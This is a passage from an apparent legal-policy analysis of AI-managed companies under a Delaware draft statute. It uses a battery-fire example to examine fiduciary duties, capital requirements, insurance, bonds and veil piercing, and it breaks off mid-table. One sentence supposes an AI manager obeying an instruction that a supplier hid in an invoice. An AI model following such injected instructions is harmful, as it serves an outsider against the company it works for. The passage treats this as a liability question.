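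Under the standard of conduct in Section 81-301 of the Delaware General Assembly draft, the AI manager must follow the operating agreement and the statute and document every action in a signed record. The operating agreement cannot change these requirements, but the section sets no consequence if the manager violates them.

The duty to keep records covers actions but not reasons, rejected alternatives or decisions to do nothing. Under the business judgment rule, a judge would want to know what information the manager considered before it decided to skip the safety tests, but the record might not even show that the manager made that decision. The draft should require a record of every significant decision, including decisions not to act, and of the information the manager used.

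Under section 81-405, which is a single sentence, the owner owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. In most limited liability companies with separate managers, by contrast, the managers owe these duties and an owner who stays out of the business does not.

The change makes sense because the owner has money and chooses the software. But a sole owner who takes money from a company that can pay its debts harms nobody else. The duty matters mainly when the company cannot pay, when it protects creditors, including accident victims.

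#### Who could enforce the owner's duty

Suppose the owner, not the software, arranged the overpriced cell contract. The battery company pays $60,000 to another of the owner's firms for cells worth $45,000. The rules on dividends may not apply, because the money goes to a separate firm and not to the owner. The duty of loyalty clearly applies, and the company has a claim against the owner for $15,000. However, section 81-702 lets only the owner sue in the company's name.

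The draft gives other people some power over the owner, but little of it fits this case:

- **The AI manager** cannot start a lawsuit in the company's name. It could perhaps defend the company if the owner sued, but the owner can replace it.
- **A creditor** can make the owner put in the capital that the draft requires. That right does not extend to breaches of loyalty or care.
- **A new owner** could sue the old one. But the draft makes a buyer liable for all of the seller's obligations, so a buyer who knew about the breach would have reason to stay away.
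- **The Secretary of State**, as administrator of the sandbox, could order the company dissolved because the owner had violated the statute. This would end the business without recovering the money.
- **A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General** can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the company for cause, and the court may order a different remedy instead. A judge might use this power to order repayment, though the draft does not mention that possibility.
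- **A receiver** whom the court appoints to close the company could probably sue the owner, because closing a company includes bringing its lawsuits. The draft does not explain how this fits with the rule that only the owner may sue.

Judges are unlikely to read the statute broadly to help creditors. In *CML V v. Bax* (2011), the Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors of an insolvent limited liability company could not bring a derivative suit, because the statute reserved that right for the company's owners. Creditors' most reliable route is federal bankruptcy law, which passes a bankrupt company's claims to a trustee. Bankruptcy takes time and money, and nobody will pay a trustee's lawyers if only $15,000 can be recovered.

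The trustee will sometimes have a claim against the owner. Suppose the owner never checked whether the manager tested the batteries, and a court decides that this breached the duty of care. The company's loss would then include the $1 million it owes the family. If the trustee recovered the $800,000 the company lacks from the owner, it could pay the family in full. Limited liability would not prevent this, because the owner would be paying for its own breach. In the sandbox, the owner would itself be a company, possibly with few assets, so the trustee might use *USACafes* to seek the money from the people who controlled it.

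The duty also has a minor effect even if the company brings no claim. If someone sues the owner personally over the business, the AIC must normally reimburse the owner, but it does not have to if the claim arises from the owner's breach of loyalty or care.

An owner might be able to avoid much of this in advance through the operating agreement. The draft lists the rules that the agreement cannot change, and section 81-405 is not among them. The owner alone writes the agreement and could reduce the duties to a ban on bad faith and deliberate wrongdoing, which the agreement cannot remove. A court might object that the agreement can restrict only the rights of the owner and the manager, not those of the company. Two short amendments would settle these points. One would add section 81-405 to the protected list, and the other would let creditors enforce it on the company's behalf when the company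 cannot pay its debts, as they already can with the owner's duty to supply capital.

### Choosing who owes the duty

A legislature could assign fiduciary duties to the AI manager, the owner, a human overseer or the software's developer. Kanojia (2026) argues that corporate law has no coherent theory of who is accountable when an AI system doing an officer's work breaches an officer's duties, so a statute that doesn't specify who holds them could lead to years of litigation.

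| Who owes the duty | How it fails | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI manager | A court finds a breach and nobody pays | The same AI system repeats the breach at a sister company |
| Owner | The people who lose money cannot sue, or the owner has no assets | AICs fail after overpaying the owner's other firms, and no claim follows |
| Human overseer | The overseer approves decisions without understanding them | One person oversees hundreds of companies and never refuses anything |
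| Developer | The developer owes loyalty to companies with opposing interests | Companies using the same software pay each other prices far from the market's |

Giving the AI manager a fiduciary duty could help the company recover from outsiders, because courts can hold them liable for knowingly helping a fiduciary commit a breach. If a supplier hid an instruction in an invoice and the battery company's manager obeyed it, a finding that the manager had breached its duty could help the company recover from the supplier. Delaware's draft may already make the manager a fiduciary. It calls the manager an agent of the company and lets general legal principles fill gaps in the statute, and those principles treat agents as fiduciaries. Adding a sentence to confirm that the manager is a fiduciary would remove the doubt.

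AI fiduciaries might also serve alongside human directors, who could still be sued. A proposal described in Oxford Law Blogs (2024) would appoint AIs as independent directors with adapted duties, on the theory that a mixed board would make fewer mistakes than an all-human one.

A human overseer keeps someone in the company who has a career and savings to lose. Armour and Eidenmüller accept in *Self-Driving Corporations?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) that once software can run a company, requiring human directors will serve mainly to regulate it. Rhee would require human directors and officers in every corporation and bar AI managers from other firms that are publicly traded or very large. He suggests size thresholds of $10 billion in assets, $1 billion in net assets and 5,000 employees. Under his rules, the battery company could use an AI manager.

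However, fiduciary law requires little of such an overseer. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that shareholders could successfully challenge directors' decisions about AI in only a few situations, such as when directors completely failed to consider the company's interests. A person who reads a monthly report and asks one question will usually avoid liability. Directors may have less protection when they rely on software, because Delaware protects those who rely in good faith on officers, employees and experts, and Mojica argues that an AI system does not fit any of these categories.

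The argument for imposing fiduciary duties on developers comes from proposals about services for individuals. Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed more than a decade ago that digital platforms should owe their users loyalty, care and confidentiality, though Marks notes that the idea never took hold in law. Erickson (2026) argues that chatbots with access to users' private lives should meet a standard of care that reflects this access, and compares them with lawyers and surgeons. Confidentiality would work well for AI-run companies, because a developer could promise it to every customer at once. Loyalty would not, because a developer whose software manages both the battery company and its cell supplier cannot get the best price for each. Whether developers should pay for defective software is a separate question, since they could be held liable without being fiduciaries.

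The owner is the best party to bear the duty that carries a sanction, provided that creditors can enforce it and that, where the owner is itself a company, the duty extends to the people who control that company. The AI manager should have to meet the same standard of conduct, and regulators can test whether it does before the company starts trading. If a company had no owner, nobody would bear the sanction, even if the manager were well trained, and the company's victims could recover only from its own money or insurance.

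## Setting capital and insurance requirements

If the battery company's product burns down a house, the family can collect what the company holds plus whatever an insurer or the owner pays. Requiring the company to hold more money therefore lets the family collect more. It may also prevent the fire, because a company with more to lose has a stronger incentive to test its batteries. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this incentive depends on the company's wealth.

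### Why a poor company skips its safety tests

A court cannot collect more than a defendant has. Someone with $30,000 will therefore treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its expected costs picks the level of care that makes this sum as small as possible:

cost of care + chance of harm × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

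In a later article, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) writes the firm's sum as x + p(x) min(y, h), where x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of harm at that level of care, y the firm's assets and h the harm. Society bears the whole harm, so the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. The two sums differ whenever the firm's assets are less than the harm it could cause.

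For the battery company, whose $5,000 tests halve the 2% annual chance of a $1 million fire, the sums work out as follows.

| Company's assets | Expected cost to the company without tests | Expected cost with tests |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| $500,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $1,000,000 or more | $20,000 | $15,000 |

With its present $200,000, the company skips the tests, because they cost $5,000 and save it only $2,000. It would break even with $500,000 in assets, which is the cost of the tests divided by the reduction in risk ($5,000 ÷ 1%). The size of the harm does not affect this figure as long as the harm exceeds the company's assets. A regulator who wants the tests done therefore needs to know what they cost and how well they work, but does not need an estimate of the worst possible fire.

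The table assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any fire its defective batteries cause, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so testing would remove its liability instead of halving it. The tests would then save the company 2% of $200,000, or $4,000. That is still less than they cost, but the break-even point would fall to $250,000. A negligence rule has this advantage only if the family can prove that nobody ran the tests.

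Companies can also stay in business when they should close if their assets are small relative to the harm they could cause. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A smaller example is a battery seller that earns $10,000 a year but should close because it creates $20,000 a year in expected harm. With $200,000 in assets, it expects to pay only $4,000 of that harm, so it stays open.

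### Whose calculation it is

In a small firm run by its owner, the person who decides about the tests also bears any loss. In the battery company, the AI manager decides, but the money is ultimately the owner's. Raising the company's capital to more than $500,000 therefore changes the decision only if something makes the AI manager take the owner's losses into account.

Extra capital can affect whether the tests are run if the software manager's goal is to maximise the owner's return. The software will then make the same calculation as the owner, probably more exactly. The owner can also read the safety reports and order the tests, and is more likely to do so with $500,000 at stake than with $200,000. But if the manager is pursuing a sales target and the owner never looks, extra capital has no effect on the tests, though the family would still collect $500,000 instead of $200,000. In an ownerless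 company, that larger payment may be all that extra capital achieves, unless the software protects its resources in the way Arbel and colleagues expect.

Human-run firms often have more to lose in a bankruptcy than their cash, because they lose their trained staff and their managers' careers can be ruined. The owner of a bankrupt AI-run company can put the same software in charge of a new company the next day, so cash makes up more of what is at stake. A capital requirement that is adequate for a human-run battery seller may therefore be too low for an AI-run one.

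A regulator could test whether a higher capital requirement leads to more safety testing or only compensates victims by raising it for some companies first. If those companies then buy more safety tests than the rest, someone is responding to having more money at stake. If they don't, the regulator will need another way to prevent fires.

### Delaware's capital rules

Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, the owner must start an AIC with enough cash or cash equivalents to make it "adequately capitalized". Section 81-102 defines this by five conditions, all of which the AIC must meet:

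1. It is able to continue as a going concern.
2. It has sufficient capital for the businesses it is in.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its total assets exceed its total liabilities, including contingent ones, plus a minimum capital amount.
5. Its cash and cash equivalents at least equal the minimum capital amount.

The fourth and fifth conditions are both needed because a company can meet one without the other. A company that borrows cash to reach the minimum meets the fifth but not the fourth, since the loan adds as much to its liabilities as to its assets. A company with a valuable warehouse but no cash meets the fourth but not the fifth.

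Under the draft, the Secretary of State sets the minimum capital amount. The draft contains no figure, formula or list of factors, and it leaves open whether every AIC would have the same minimum. The most important number in its system of creditor protection is therefore up to the official who has told the AI Commission how much revenue AICs could bring the state.

#### Counting a fire that has not happened

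The draft does not explain how to value a contingent liability, which is a debt that will arise only if something happens, such as a fire. Suppose the minimum is $100,000. The battery company, with $200,000 and no debts, passes the fourth condition if a possible fire is valued at zero, which is how an accountant would normally treat a 2% chance, or at its expected cost of $20,000. It fails if the fire is valued at its full $1 million. Pearson warns of this kind of gap in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, noting that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and insurers met their legal standards while carrying large risks that their balance sheets left out.

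#### The duty to top up

Section 81-402 obliges the owner to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce this on the AIC's behalf. After a fire, the company owes the family $1 million, so the fourth condition requires assets of more than $1.1 million, but the company has only $200,000. Read literally, the draft obliges the owner to add a little over $900,000, and the family can sue to enforce this.

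That would leave very little of limited liability. The owner would point to section 81-303, under which a member is not liable for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. The family would reply that the contribution is a separate duty and that the draft expressly gives creditors the right to enforce it. Both readings are respectable. The General Assembly should choose between them before passing the bill, because the choice determines whether accident victims or owners bear the loss from an underfunded AIC. (A shortage of capital can also weaken the owner's protection from the AIC's debts, which is a matter for the rules on when owners pay.)

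Even on the family's reading, the duty is useful only to the extent that the owner can pay. In the sandbox, the owner would itself be a company, and the draft does not expressly require that company to keep the capital it had to show when it applied.

The duty is also hard to enforce before a fire, because the people who most need the company to hold more money are its future victims, who are not yet creditors and so can't sue. Suppliers are creditors, but they have little reason to sue over the capital if their invoices are paid on time. The draft also doesn't require an AIC to publish its balance. A bank, which could lose its licence for misreporting, could report the balance to the registry every month.

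#### Limits on payouts

Section 81-407 forbids any payment to the owner that would leave the AIC inadequately capitalized. With a $100,000 minimum and no debts, the battery company could pay out just under $100,000. Under section 81-408, an owner who takes more must return the excess, but only if it knew the payment broke the rule. The AI manager may decide on payouts by itself, so an owner who leaves dividends to the software and never reads the accounts could claim not to have known. The top-up duty applies regardless of what the owner knew, so it covers much of this gap.

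The draft's definition of cash excludes any account balance that the company has pledged as collateral or that is "otherwise restricted". This stops a company from counting money it has already promised to a lender. But it also excludes money locked in an account solely for accident victims, even though an AI manager cannot spend or move that money. The definition should make an exception for such accounts.

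### How much to require

A minimum slightly above $500,000 would make the tests worthwhile, and $1 million would also pay the family in full, but either would be expensive. Suppose the owner could earn 8% a year elsewhere, while the short-term securities that Delaware's draft accepts pay 4%. Every extra $100,000 in the company then costs the owner $4,000 a year, so raising the company's capital from $200,000 to $500,000 costs $12,000 a year. The tests cost $5,000 and prevent $10,000 of expected harm, so the owner would give up $12,000 for a net benefit of $5,000.

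Requiring the tests by law would cost $5,000. Shavell's 2005 article leaves out this option because it assumes that the state cannot observe how careful anyone is. Where an inspector can check a precaution, as with a battery test, a direct rule is cheaper. A capital requirement is more useful for the many decisions that no inspector can list in advance, such as how quickly the manager responds to a customer's report of smoke.

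High minimums also shut out useful businesses. If the battery company earns $60,000 a year before paying for tests and causes $20,000 of expected harm, society gains $40,000 a year from it even when it tests nothing. A founder with only $200,000 will close if the minimum is $500,000, and society will lose that gain. Shavell proves that the best minimum is always below the full harm. He also finds that a minimum is worth having only if the average gain from an activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care. Battery sellers like this one gain more than that, so by this rule they should face no minimum. However, people in his model cannot add to their assets, so a minimum can only keep out those who have too little. Many company owners can put in more money, which makes a moderate minimum easier to defend than the model suggests.

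Pearson compares capital requirements to a tax that can drive activity elsewhere. If American banks had to meet an 80% capital requirement, much lending would move to less regulated firms. Requiring AI agents with no owner to post capital before they can register would also make them do business outside the system first, because they would have to earn or borrow the capital.

Several European countries abandoned high minimums for ordinary companies for similar reasons. In 1999, the European Court of Justice ruled in the *Centros* case that a Danish couple could register a company in England, which had no minimum for private companies, and run it in Denmark. Founders elsewhere began to do the same. France abolished its €7,500 minimum for small companies in 2003, Germany introduced a company that founders can start with one euro in 2008, and the Netherlands dropped its €18,000 minimum in 2012.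 Governments wanted to stop losing registrations to other countries and to make starting a business cheaper. The old minimums had also protected creditors poorly, because they were the same for a consultancy as for a chemical plant and a company could soon spend the money on ordinary expenses such as rent.

Delaware's draft avoids the last fault by requiring the AIC to keep its capital for as long as it trades. But founders could avoid the minimum by forming an ordinary Delaware company.

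### Splitting one company into ten

An owner can also escape a capital requirement by dividing the business. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents a model by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca treats legal personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and examines when that grant is compatible with proper care. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can spread one activity over many of them. Zucca concludes that a capital requirement for each entity then becomes ineffective.

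Suppose the owner replaces the battery company with ten sister companies. Each has a tenth of the sales, so it has a tenth of the risk (0.2% a year, or 0.1% with tests) and pays a tenth of the cost of testing. But a fire still does $1 million of damage. If the owner also divides the $200,000 equally, each company would spend $500 on testing to reduce its expected loss by $20 (0.1% of $20,000).

The table compares this with three ways to regulate the ten companies, and with the original company.

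| Arrangement | Money available after a fire | Cost of tests per company | Saving from tests per company | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $200,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Ten companies, same money | $20,000 | $500 | $20 | $200,000 |
| Ten companies, minimum scaled to sales | $50,000 | $500 | $50 | $500,000 |
| Ten companies, flat minimum of $500,000 | $500,000 | $500 | $500 | $5,000,000 |
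| Ten companies answering for each other's debts | $500,000 | $500 | $500 | $500,000 |

A capital minimum scaled to sales does nothing to deter an owner from splitting one company into ten, though it seems fair because a company with a tenth of the business holds a tenth of the money. The owner holds $500,000 in total either way, but after the split each company's gain from testing falls from the full cost of testing to a tenth of it. With a flat minimum of $500,000, testing still breaks even for each company, and splitting into ten would require an extra $4.5 million in capital, so few owners would attempt it. The drawback is that a genuinely small repair shop with $6,000 a year in profit must also find $500,000.

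Zucca's conclusion therefore holds in this example for a scaled minimum and for a low flat one, but not for a flat minimum set at the level where testing is worth its cost. The example also fits his result that entities combining only a few units of activity keep most of the liability shield. If the owner merged three of the ten companies, the merged company would hold $60,000, leaving $940,000 of the fire losses unpaid.

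His remedy is to add up liability across all entities under common control, as in the last row. This is fair to the small repair shop, which has no sister companies and so answers only for itself. But pooling doesn't fix the shortage that existed before the split. Pooling the original $200,000 gives each of the ten companies a saving of $200, still less than the $500 the tests cost. A court also can't pool companies unless it knows which ones belong together, so the rule depends on a register that traces ownership and records which software runs each company.

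Delaware's annual tax of $1,000 per AIC would discourage some splitting. Dividing the battery company in two would cut the owner's expected liability from $4,000 a year to $2,000 and add $1,000 in tax, so the owner would still save $1,000 a year. Dividing it into ten would cut the liability to $400 but add $9,000 in tax. But if the assets and the possible harm were ten times as large, dividing the company into ten would cut expected liability by $36,000 a year for the same $9,000 in tax. The Delaware General Assembly draft also requires a separate sandbox application for each innovation, which would give the committee a chance to notice splitting. A regulator should look for groups of companies that share an owner or an AI system and all hold exactly the minimum.

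### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can provide $1 million for the family without anyone setting aside that amount, but an underfunded company has little reason to buy it. Before the insurer's overheads, full cover for the untested battery company costs 2% of $1 million, or $20,000 a year. Without insurance, the company expects to pay only $4,000 a year. The other $16,000 of the premium would protect the family but bring the owner no benefit.

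Some human owners would buy a policy anyway, because they dislike risk and have much of their savings in the business. Shavell shows that a party never buys insurance if it is indifferent to risk and its assets are worth less than the harm it could cause. An AI manager that aims to maximise expected profit is such a party. Voluntary insurance may therefore be rarer among AI-run companies than among human-run ones, even where it costs the same.

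A legislature could make insurance compulsory. In the usual form of this rule, which Shavell's 2005 article analyses, a company's assets and insurance must together reach a required sum. The battery company would need roughly $800,000 of insurance. Whether it then tests its batteries depends on what the insurer can observe.

- **The insurer can check for tests.** The premium is $16,000 without them and $8,000 with them. Testing also saves $2,000 of the company's own expected losses, so the total saving is $10,000 and the company tests.
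- **The insurer cannot check.** It charges $16,000 either way. Testing saves the company at most $2,000, and slightly less once the premium has reduced its cash, so the company skips the tests.

In the second case, compulsory insurance pays the family but does nothing to prevent the fire, and requiring full cover of $1 million would remove even the $2,000 incentive. Shavell finds that a plain capital requirement can then be better.

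Insurers can check equipment more easily than conduct. Shavell's examples are a safety device, which an inspector can see, and the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which is harder to judge. An AI manager's conduct is easier to test than a human's, because an insurer could run a copy of the AI through a thousand simulated purchasing decisions before quoting a price. The result is reliable only for the system the insurer tested, though, and Delaware's draft would let the owner install a different one without telling the registry. The policy should therefore require the owner to notify the insurer of any change. If the owner doesn't, the insurer should still pay a family's claim and recover the money from the owner, because the family cannot check which software the company was running.

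Insurers could also agree on common tests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment, and proposes auditable minimum standards that an AI agent would have to meet before anyone insures it. Such standards would speed up underwriting, show customers how to avoid losses and help courts decide what counts as reasonable care.

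Section 81-704 of Delaware's draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it. A policy does not count towards the minimum capital amount, so a fully insured company must hold as much cash as an uninsured one. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* says the AIC arguably poses a new challenge for insurers that cover directors and officers. An AIC has no directors or officers, so such a policy would need to be rewritten to cover the owner.

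### Bonds

Werbach would require a surety bond for the fullest of his three registration tiers. A surety is a firm, often an insurer, that promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the company fails to meet an obligation. Unlike an ordinary insurer, it then has a right to recover the money from the company. A surety that doubts it will be repaid usually asks for collateral or a solvent person's guarantee.

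For an AI-run company, that request may do more good than the bond itself. If the battery company's owner personally guarantees an $800,000 bond, the owner and the company together have the full $1 million at stake, and the tests are worth $10,000 to them. The surety, a private firm, has then restored an insider with something to lose, without a court having to pierce the veil. If the surety takes collateral from the company instead, the manager at least can't spend that money.

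Werbach proposes posting the bond through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money when set conditions are met. A smart contract can check a simple condition, such as whether a court judgment has gone unpaid for 30 days, but it can't decide whether a battery was defective. If the bond stayed the same size while sales grew, it would become too small, and this might go unnoticed until judgments exceeded the bonds meant to pay them.

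### When every company fails together

Insurance works because accidents usually happen to different people at different times. Suppose 100 battery companies with unrelated owners test their batteries, each with a 1% chance a year of a fire that causes $1 million in damage. Each company can pay $200,000, and one insurer covers the remaining $800,000 from reserves of $4 million. On average there is one fire a year. If the fires are independent, the reserves fall short only when more than five happen in the same year, which is about one year in 1,900.

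Now suppose all 100 companies use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update leads every manager to approve cells that overheat. The average is still one fire a year, but a year with a faulty update has 100 fires and $80 million of claims. The insurer's reserves provide $40,000 per family, and with the company's $200,000 each family gets $240,000 for a $1 million house. Insuring more companies that use the same model would only increase the claims in such a year.

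*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) gives a formula for the same problem. If a provider covers N customers, the expected annual cost of a shared failure is its annual probability times N times the average loss per customer. With illustrative figures of a 1% probability, 100,000 customers and a $50,000 average loss, the expected cost is $50 million a year, but the provider would owe $5 billion in the year the failure happened. The paper recommends private insurance for ordinary harm and a public or pooled layer for shared failures.

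Insurance regulators have a solvency standard that requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, or all but the worst year in 200. According to Legal Theory Blog, Zucca warns that such a standard can give companies almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures. If the faulty update has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, it falls outside the standard, and nobody has to hold capital for it. Halving that chance would prevent $200,000 of expected harm a year across the 100 companies, but it would not reduce anyone's capital requirement.

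Setting capital requirements per model would address this directly. A regulator would add up the possible losses of every company that a model runs and require a fund of that size. This again needs a register that records each company's software. Building the fund from annual contributions would be too slow. In the 100-company example, a fair levy of $8,000 per company brings in $800,000 a year, so the fund would take a century to reach $80 million, and the failure would more likely than not happen first. Someone therefore has to supply the capital at the start. Zucca would require the developer to hold it, since the developer is best able to prevent the defect, but that depends on making developers liable.

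### What insurers have been selling

Insurers both entered this market and retreated from it in 2025 and 2026. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty AI tools through the start-up Armilla. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which classifies AI risks as covered, excluded or unmentioned in policies, also refers to aiSure, a product of the reinsurer Munich Re. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, October 2026) reported that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, had raised $10 million. Harbor wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. That would make it an insurer able to observe care in Shavell's sense, although $10 million would cover little of the loss if many clients' agents failed at once.

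The retreat has affected the policies that businesses already have. According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), since 1 January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude liability related to generative AI from commercial general liability policies, which a battery seller would normally rely on after a fire. The insurer W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional and management policies. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers had not checked their cover.

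How much a policy covers will depend largely on how courts read its AI exclusion. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over these exclusions because AI is now used in nearly all commercial activity. After a battery fire, for example, the insurer could argue that the loss arose from AI because a language model chose the cells, while the company could argue that it arose from a defective cell. If AI agents make all of a company's decisions, a broad exclusion might leave the policy covering almost nothing. Coverage is also uncertain under older policies without an exclusion because, as Rosanes (2026) points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, they were not written with AI agents in mind. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that cyber insurers, which have spent years defining what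 counts as a hack, are revising their policies for the same reason.

*Three Ceilings* estimates how the exclusions affect firms that sell expert services, assuming that a firm without cover can pay only 15% of what it could pay with insurance. When the insurance applied, the firm's ability to pay was the tightest limit on its liability in 3 of 24 modelled cases. After the exclusion, it was the tightest limit in 11 cases, and between 10 and 18 when the assumed share varied from 5% to 25%. The battery company, with $200,000 towards a $1 million fire, could pay 20%, which is within the range of assumed shares.

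Insurers may be withdrawing because they fear a shared failure, or because they lack the claims data to set a price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists dependence on a handful of model providers among the catastrophes that insurers need to study, but *Three Ceilings* notes that insurers do not give fear of a shared failure as a reason in their exclusion forms. Cover should return as claims data accumulates if a lack of data is the reason, but if insurers fear a shared failure, more data will not help and the market will need a public or pooled layer.

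Where no insurer will cover an AI-run company, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban, and insurers, not legislators, decide when it ends. A legislature that wants to allow such companies should therefore let them meet a required total with any mix of insurance, bonds and cash locked away for victims. It should base the total on the harm one accident could cause, not on sales, and treat sister companies as one company. For the battery company, the total would be $1 million, and most of it would have to come from an insurer or surety that has examined the software. The regulator should publish how many applicants each year could not find an insurer or surety.

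## Deciding when owners and developers pay

Suppose the battery company had no insurance and never held more than its $200,000. After a fire that does $1 million of damage, it pays the family in Ohio everything it has and still owes $800,000. The family, or its home insurer, bears that loss unless a court can make somebody else pay.

The shop that sold the battery is the easiest party to recover damages from. When a manufacturer is insolvent, Ohio's product liability statute lets a victim sue the seller as if it were the manufacturer, so a well-insured shop might pay the whole $800,000. But the shop did not choose the AI manager, and there is no shop to sue when a company sells directly to the public. The owner and the software's developer had more power to prevent the fire, but the law makes it harder to recover damages from either of them.

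### When courts pierce the veil

A plaintiff who wants a court to pierce the veil usually has to prove that the owner and the company were not really separate, and that treating them as separate would protect a fraud or a similar injustice. Judges look at how far the owner controlled the company, whether the owner mixed personal and company money, whether the company kept proper records, and whether it had enough capital for its business. Delaware's courts are stricter than most because they require proof that someone misused the company form itself, and an unpaid judgment does not prove that.

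An AI manager makes several of these signs less useful. Mixing money is typically a careless human's mistake, such as paying the rent on a flat from the company's account, but software can run ten companies as a single business and still post every payment to the right ledger. Control becomes ambiguous, because an owner who never interferes does not dominate the company in the ordinary sense but could rewrite the manager's instructions in a minute. Fraud normally requires somebody who meant to deceive, and there may be no such person when an AI makes the decisions. Having too little capital is the one common ground that stays as easy to prove as before, because a court can check the company's bank balance in the same way whoever runs it.

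Even with human managers, nobody can predict well when courts will "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners liable for a company's debts. Macey (2014) calls the doctrine "shrouded in misperception and confusion". In 1991 Robert Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in 40% of about 1,600 published American decisions. Plaintiffs with contract claims won 42% of the time and accident victims only 31%. One would expect the reverse, since accident victims had no chance to protect themselves. In 2010 Peter Oh found that plaintiffs won just under half of 2,908 cases, and that accident victims did better than contract creditors.

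Scholars also disagree about why judges hold owners liable. Macey and Joshua Mitts argued that three aims explain the decisions: carrying out a regulatory statute, preventing fraud by shareholders, and protecting the goals of bankruptcy law. They did not include thin capital or sloppy record-keeping. Douglas Barnard and Oh describe a re-examination of that result in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog. They coded 1,000 opinions by hand, used them to train a model that classified 16,202 more, and found that capital and formalities such as record-keeping do matter. Combinations of words and phrases mattered more than any single factor. However, the study covers what judges write, and a judge may decide a case first and mention thin capital afterwards.

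An unpredictable rule can still affect safety. Suppose the battery company's owner has $800,000 in savings, and let *p* be the chance that a court makes the owner pay after a fire. Tests that cut the annual risk by one percentage point then save the owner and the company together:

1% × ($200,000 + *p* × $800,000)

The tests cost $5,000, so they are worth buying once *p* exceeds 37.5%. Thompson's overall rate of 40% is just above that threshold, but his rate for accident victims is only 31%. The true value of *p* is probably lower than both rates, because they leave out victims who never sued. The calculation also assumes that the AI manager counts the owner's savings as well as the company's cash, which it will do only if its instructions require it to.

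### One taxi business, ten companies

*Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which New York's highest court decided in 1966, is the best-known case of an owner splitting a business to limit what victims can collect. A taxi owned by the Seon Cab Corporation ran down John Walkovszky. Seon owned two cabs and carried the minimum insurance the law required, $10,000 on each. William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies. According to the complaint, they shared financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages, and operated as a single business.

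The court ruled by five votes to two that the complaint did not state a valid claim against Carlton. Judge Stanley Fuld separated two arguments that Walkovszky had combined. If the ten companies were fragments of one larger business, a victim might be able to collect from the larger business. To collect from Carlton personally, Walkovszky had to show that the companies were a front for Carlton's own business, for instance that Carlton moved his own money in and out of them whenever it suited him. Carrying only $10,000 of insurance did not make Carlton personally liable, because that was the amount the legislature required. Fuld wrote that the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low.

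Judge Kenneth Keating dissented. He would have held the owners responsible because they had deliberately taken out the profits and left the companies unable to meet claims that a taxi business was bound to face. Walkovszky later rewrote his complaint to allege that Carlton was doing business personally, and the courts let it go ahead.

Under Fuld's reasoning, an owner who divided the battery company into ten would be fairly safe from liability, especially with software keeping the accounts, but the sister companies would be more likely to be held liable. If the owner had split the original $200,000 among them, though, collecting from all ten would recover only that $200,000. Fuld's approach can therefore undo the split and still leave the $800,000 uncovered, while Keating's would make the owner liable.

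A low capital requirement could leave victims worse off than no requirement. Fuld treated the legal minimum in the case as sufficient. If a state requires $100,000, a judge may likewise regard every company that holds $100,000 as properly funded, even where one accident can cost ten times as much.

### The owner's shield in Delaware's draft

Section 81-303 of the Delaware General Assembly draft would codify something like Fuld's reasoning. It keeps the usual rule that an AIC's debts are its own, and provides that neglecting formalities is not by itself a reason to make the owner pay. If the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act or omission at issue, the section also bars claims that the AIC was merely the owner's instrument or that the owner is responsible under agency law.

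This would be an improvement, because it replaces a vague test with one that an accountant can partly apply. But it is unclear which moment counts. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and the battery company skips its tests in March, when it has $200,000. In April it spends $120,000 on vans. In May, with $80,000 in cash, it ships the battery that later burns the house down. The owner will say that the relevant omission was in March, when the company had more than the minimum. The family will say that the shipment in May is what counts. They will also argue that the company never had adequate capital, because the definition requires enough for the business it is in, and $200,000 is not enough for a business that can destroy a $1 million house. If judges accept that argument, the shield will protect few owners of risky companies.

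Losing this protection lets the family try to pierce the veil under ordinary law, but it does not itself make the owner liable, and the outcome is uncertain. Separately, the family could try to enforce the owner's duty to top up the AIC's capital, which might cover the whole $800,000.

Even when an AIC is well funded, its owner is liable in two cases: using it to commit fraud or a "willful violation of law", and causing or allowing it to do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The table applies the draft to several versions of the fire.

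| What happened before the fire | Does the owner owe the $800,000? |
|---|---|
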